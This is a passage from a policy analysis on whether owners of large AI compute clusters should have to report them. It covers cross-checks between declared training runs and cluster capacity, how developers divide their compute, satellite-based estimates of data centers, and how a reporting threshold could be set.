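Suppose the cluster has one user, a developer that declares a single training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That run accounts for about a quarter of the cluster's total. The other 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be enough for three more runs of the same size.

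There are many innocent ways to use them:

- experiments to decide how to build the model, and runs that failed;
- producing and filtering training data;
- training models that are too small to declare;
- answering customers' questions;
- running coding agents for the developer's own staff;
- safety tests, and monitors that check for misuse.

Some of the operations may also never have happened, because the 35% assumes that all the machines were in use. Any machines that were spare, under repair or newly delivered would reduce the total.

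A quarter of a developer's capacity is a high share for one declared run. In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing, of which about $500 million, or about 7%, went to the final training runs of the models it released. If officials investigated every developer whose declared runs accounted for only a quarter of its capacity, they would probably investigate all of them.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

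| Average utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Share explained by the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 86% |
| 20% | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 43% |
| 35% | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 24% |
| 60% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 14% |

The top row is realistic for reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts at tasks leaves much of a chip's speed unused. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this work (1% to 10% in their appendix), compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. If the declared run was mostly reinforcement learning and averaged 8.6% utilisation, it would have kept the whole cluster busy for all 90 days, leaving no gap to explain.

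Officials could avoid guessing by asking for chip-hours as well as operations. If the cluster has 120,000 B200s, it can supply about 259 million chip-hours in 90 days. A developer that declared a run of 64 million chip-hours would have 195 million left to account for, whatever the utilisation was.

Even then, the gap proves only that the cluster had room for more work than the developer declared, not that there was a secret training run. A small gap wouldn't rule one out either, since the developer could have trained another model on machines elsewhere.

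The comparison is more conclusive when the declared runs are too large for the cluster. At full theoretical speed, this cluster could perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or twice that at 8-bit precision. If a developer declared more than the limit and named no other machines, it either used a cluster it hadn't mentioned or got its figures wrong.

Officials could explain the gap only if they knew how the developer divided its computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every chip-hour, who used it, and for what. Each company would publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. The categories would include serving customers, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle machines.

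Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. With extra measures, they think they could limit the error to about 6%. On the example cluster, 6% is nearly 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is over a dozen times what Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam, so a very good audit could still miss a medium-sized model.

### Where developers' computing goes

Cluster reports might matter more as developers move from single large training runs to reinforcement learning, serving customers and using models in-house. A duty based on machines covers all of this work, including the growing share that a duty based on the size of one run misses.

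The best evidence on how developers divide their computing comes from financial documents. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) with the cost of training the models it released. They estimated the cost in three steps:

1. Divide the operations in a training run by the chip's peak speed and the assumed utilisation, to get the time in chip-seconds.
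2. Convert this to chip-hours.
3. Multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

The figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI's spending on inference (running finished models) come from press reports that Epoch AI collected in its analyses of the two companies' spending.

| Developer and period | R&D computing | Final training runs as a share of R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
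| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Not estimated |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Not estimated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Not estimated | $2.7 billion |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. The estimates of how much went to final training runs are rough. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%. These percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because they usually keep chips busier than experiments do.

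Still, all three shares are well below half, at companies of very different sizes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while R&D had a larger share in 2024. If final training runs took 10% to 23% of the R&D half, they used about 5% to 11% of all OpenAI's computing. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies and years.

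Model-level reporting would therefore leave out most of what a large developer does with its machines. This supports the case for cluster reports. But the same change makes cluster reports harder to interpret. When a developer used most of a cluster for one training run, the size of the cluster was a good clue to the size of the next model. GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 had, even though companies kept building larger data centers, as Epoch AI notes in its analysis of the two models. An official who had used OpenAI's growing capacity to predict the training compute of its next model would have been wrong. (The analysis expects training compute to resume its growth, so the clue may become useful again.)

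Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training a model from running it. Dean and Larsen classify the model's attempts at tasks as internal inference, while Denain and Wu count all the computing in this stage as part of the final training run. Two developers could therefore do the same work and reasonably declare very different amounts of training compute. Cluster capacity doesn't depend on how the work is classified.

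The case for cluster reports is weakest for models that a developer uses only in-house. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Officials would see this growth in cluster reports if Anthropic's providers named it as the user, but they could not tell whether the new machines were serving customers or running AI researchers inside the company. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so customers presumably account for much of the growth, but that is a guess based on its accounts.

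Anthropic has started to publish some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. A company's total compute is easier to verify than how the company divides it, because outsiders can count chips but need the company's own records to see which ones its researchers used.

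As training runs take a smaller share of a developer's computing, cluster reports become more important for measuring its total resources but less useful for predicting models or catching an undeclared run. A government mainly worried about in-house use would learn more from a short, audited breakdown of computing by purpose.

### What outsiders can see without a legal duty

Researchers already know a good deal about large clusters, even though owners don't have to report them. Pilz and colleagues built their 2025 dataset from company announcements, web searches and existing lists of supercomputers. For each system, they looked for the owner, the location, the date it started running, and the number and type of chips.

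The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Public systems are probably overrepresented because governments publish more about their systems than companies do. The researchers warn that adding a single system could noticeably change the overall picture, so they didn't compare individual companies, which is the comparison a regulator would most want.

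Epoch AI's newer database starts with physical evidence. Its researchers search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse. They also read building and air-quality permits. Then they estimate how much power the machines use from the equipment that removes their heat:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

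The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity.

Dividing the IT power by the total power per chip gives the number of chips. Often nobody outside the company knows which chips a cluster contains, so Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner had been buying, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

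Power estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong when researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Still, when Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values.

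The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. This makes it harder for others to repeat the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its results to companies.

Coverage in Epoch AI's database is improving quickly. In November 2025 it included about 15% of the AI computing that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media. Thirteen months later, it included an estimated 46%.

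Securities law also required Anthropic to disclose its computing costs before it could sell shares to the public. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, its spending in the first half of 2026 would pay for roughly 690,000 to 1.4 million chips running continuously. Epoch AI's separate estimate, the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, falls within that range. The agreement may be partly luck, because the filing's cost figure covers more than chip rental and newer chips cost more per hour. The filing also gives no locations.

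### What a legal duty would add

For a very large site that Epoch AI already tracks, a mandatory report would add little to the 90-day cross-check. If the estimate of 3 × 10²⁰ OP/s could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power, the declared training run would account for between 17% and 34% of the cluster's operations. Uncertainty about utilisation has a larger effect, and a report of location and capacity would not reduce that uncertainty.

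A legal duty would help much more with the clusters that outsiders miss, which include many sites below 100 megawatts. An American law would reach only some of the missing sites, but the owners of those sites could no longer stay off the list by avoiding publicity.

Owners could also supply facts that satellite images cannot show, such as the exact chip type, the network speed and the main user's name. The user's name is probably the most valuable, since it is often secret.

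Finally, a legal duty comes with penalties for lying. Companies can stop making announcements whenever they like, and they can hide cooling equipment. Epoch AI has succeeded so far partly because few owners have tried to fool it. A duty would still rely on honest reporting unless someone checked the answers, and satellite estimates would be a cheap way to do that. An owner that reported 5 × 10¹⁹ OP/s at a site with enough cooling for ten times as much would have to explain the discrepancy.

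### Is capacity a good proxy for danger?

The most serious objection to cluster reports is that a cluster's size doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using computing power to govern AI, accept much of this. They warn that specialised models can be dangerous even if they use little computing power, and that better algorithms and hardware will weaken rules based on computing power.

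A cluster register could miss a company like MiniMax. At $2 per chip-hour, its $141 million for R&D would rent about 8,000 chips for a year. If these were H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, their combined capacity would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ OP/s, or 8% of the 2023 trigger. A company can also spend less on experiments by learning from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, apparently to help train its own models.

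This objection is correct, and it rules out using the register to rank companies by how dangerous they are, but it is a weaker argument against the reporting duty itself. A cluster's capacity is a good enough reason to ask for its address, since reporting takes the owner little effort, though it would be a poor reason to shut the cluster down. Training and running the largest general-purpose models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so the register would cover the sites where that work happens. For small specialised models, governments need a different tool, such as a lower training threshold or direct tests of what a model can do.

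Critics can also point out that many large clusters do ordinary work. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta was using about half of its AI computing to recommend posts and advertisements. Most entries in a register would probably need no follow-up.

But owners can quickly switch a cluster from ordinary work to advanced AI. Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025 and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Its existing chips gave it a head start. If owners had to report only the clusters they currently used for advanced AI, the government would learn about such a change after it happened. It would be better to cover all clusters capable of advanced AI work and let owners state each cluster's main use in a line or two. Officials would also not need to ask about a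 cluster that runs an advertising system.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as computing capacity grows. Pilz and colleagues found that the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. In June 2023, the leading system in their data had a capacity of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ OP/s at 16-bit precision, about one-seventh of the order's threshold of 10²⁰. They projected that the leading system would reach 10²¹ OP/s in June 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has already passed that level, although Epoch AI counts whole sites and Pilz and colleagues counted individual systems.

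One solution is to set the threshold as a percentage of the largest cluster's capacity. Pilz and colleagues did this in their survey, which included a system only if it had at least 1% of the capacity of the largest system at the time. A law could use 10%, which would now be about 1.5 × 10²⁰ OP/s. The list of covered clusters would stay short, and Congress would not have to keep amending the threshold.

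A relative threshold rises every time someone builds a bigger cluster, so owners of medium-sized clusters would drop off the list even as better algorithms let them train more capable models on the same machines. A fixed threshold that officials could move in either direction, as the 2023 order allowed, seems safer. If they failed to update it, they would receive more reports than they needed, which is a fairly mild failure. Even several hundred clusters would produce fewer reports a year than the 1,400 responses that EIA expects from its electricity survey.
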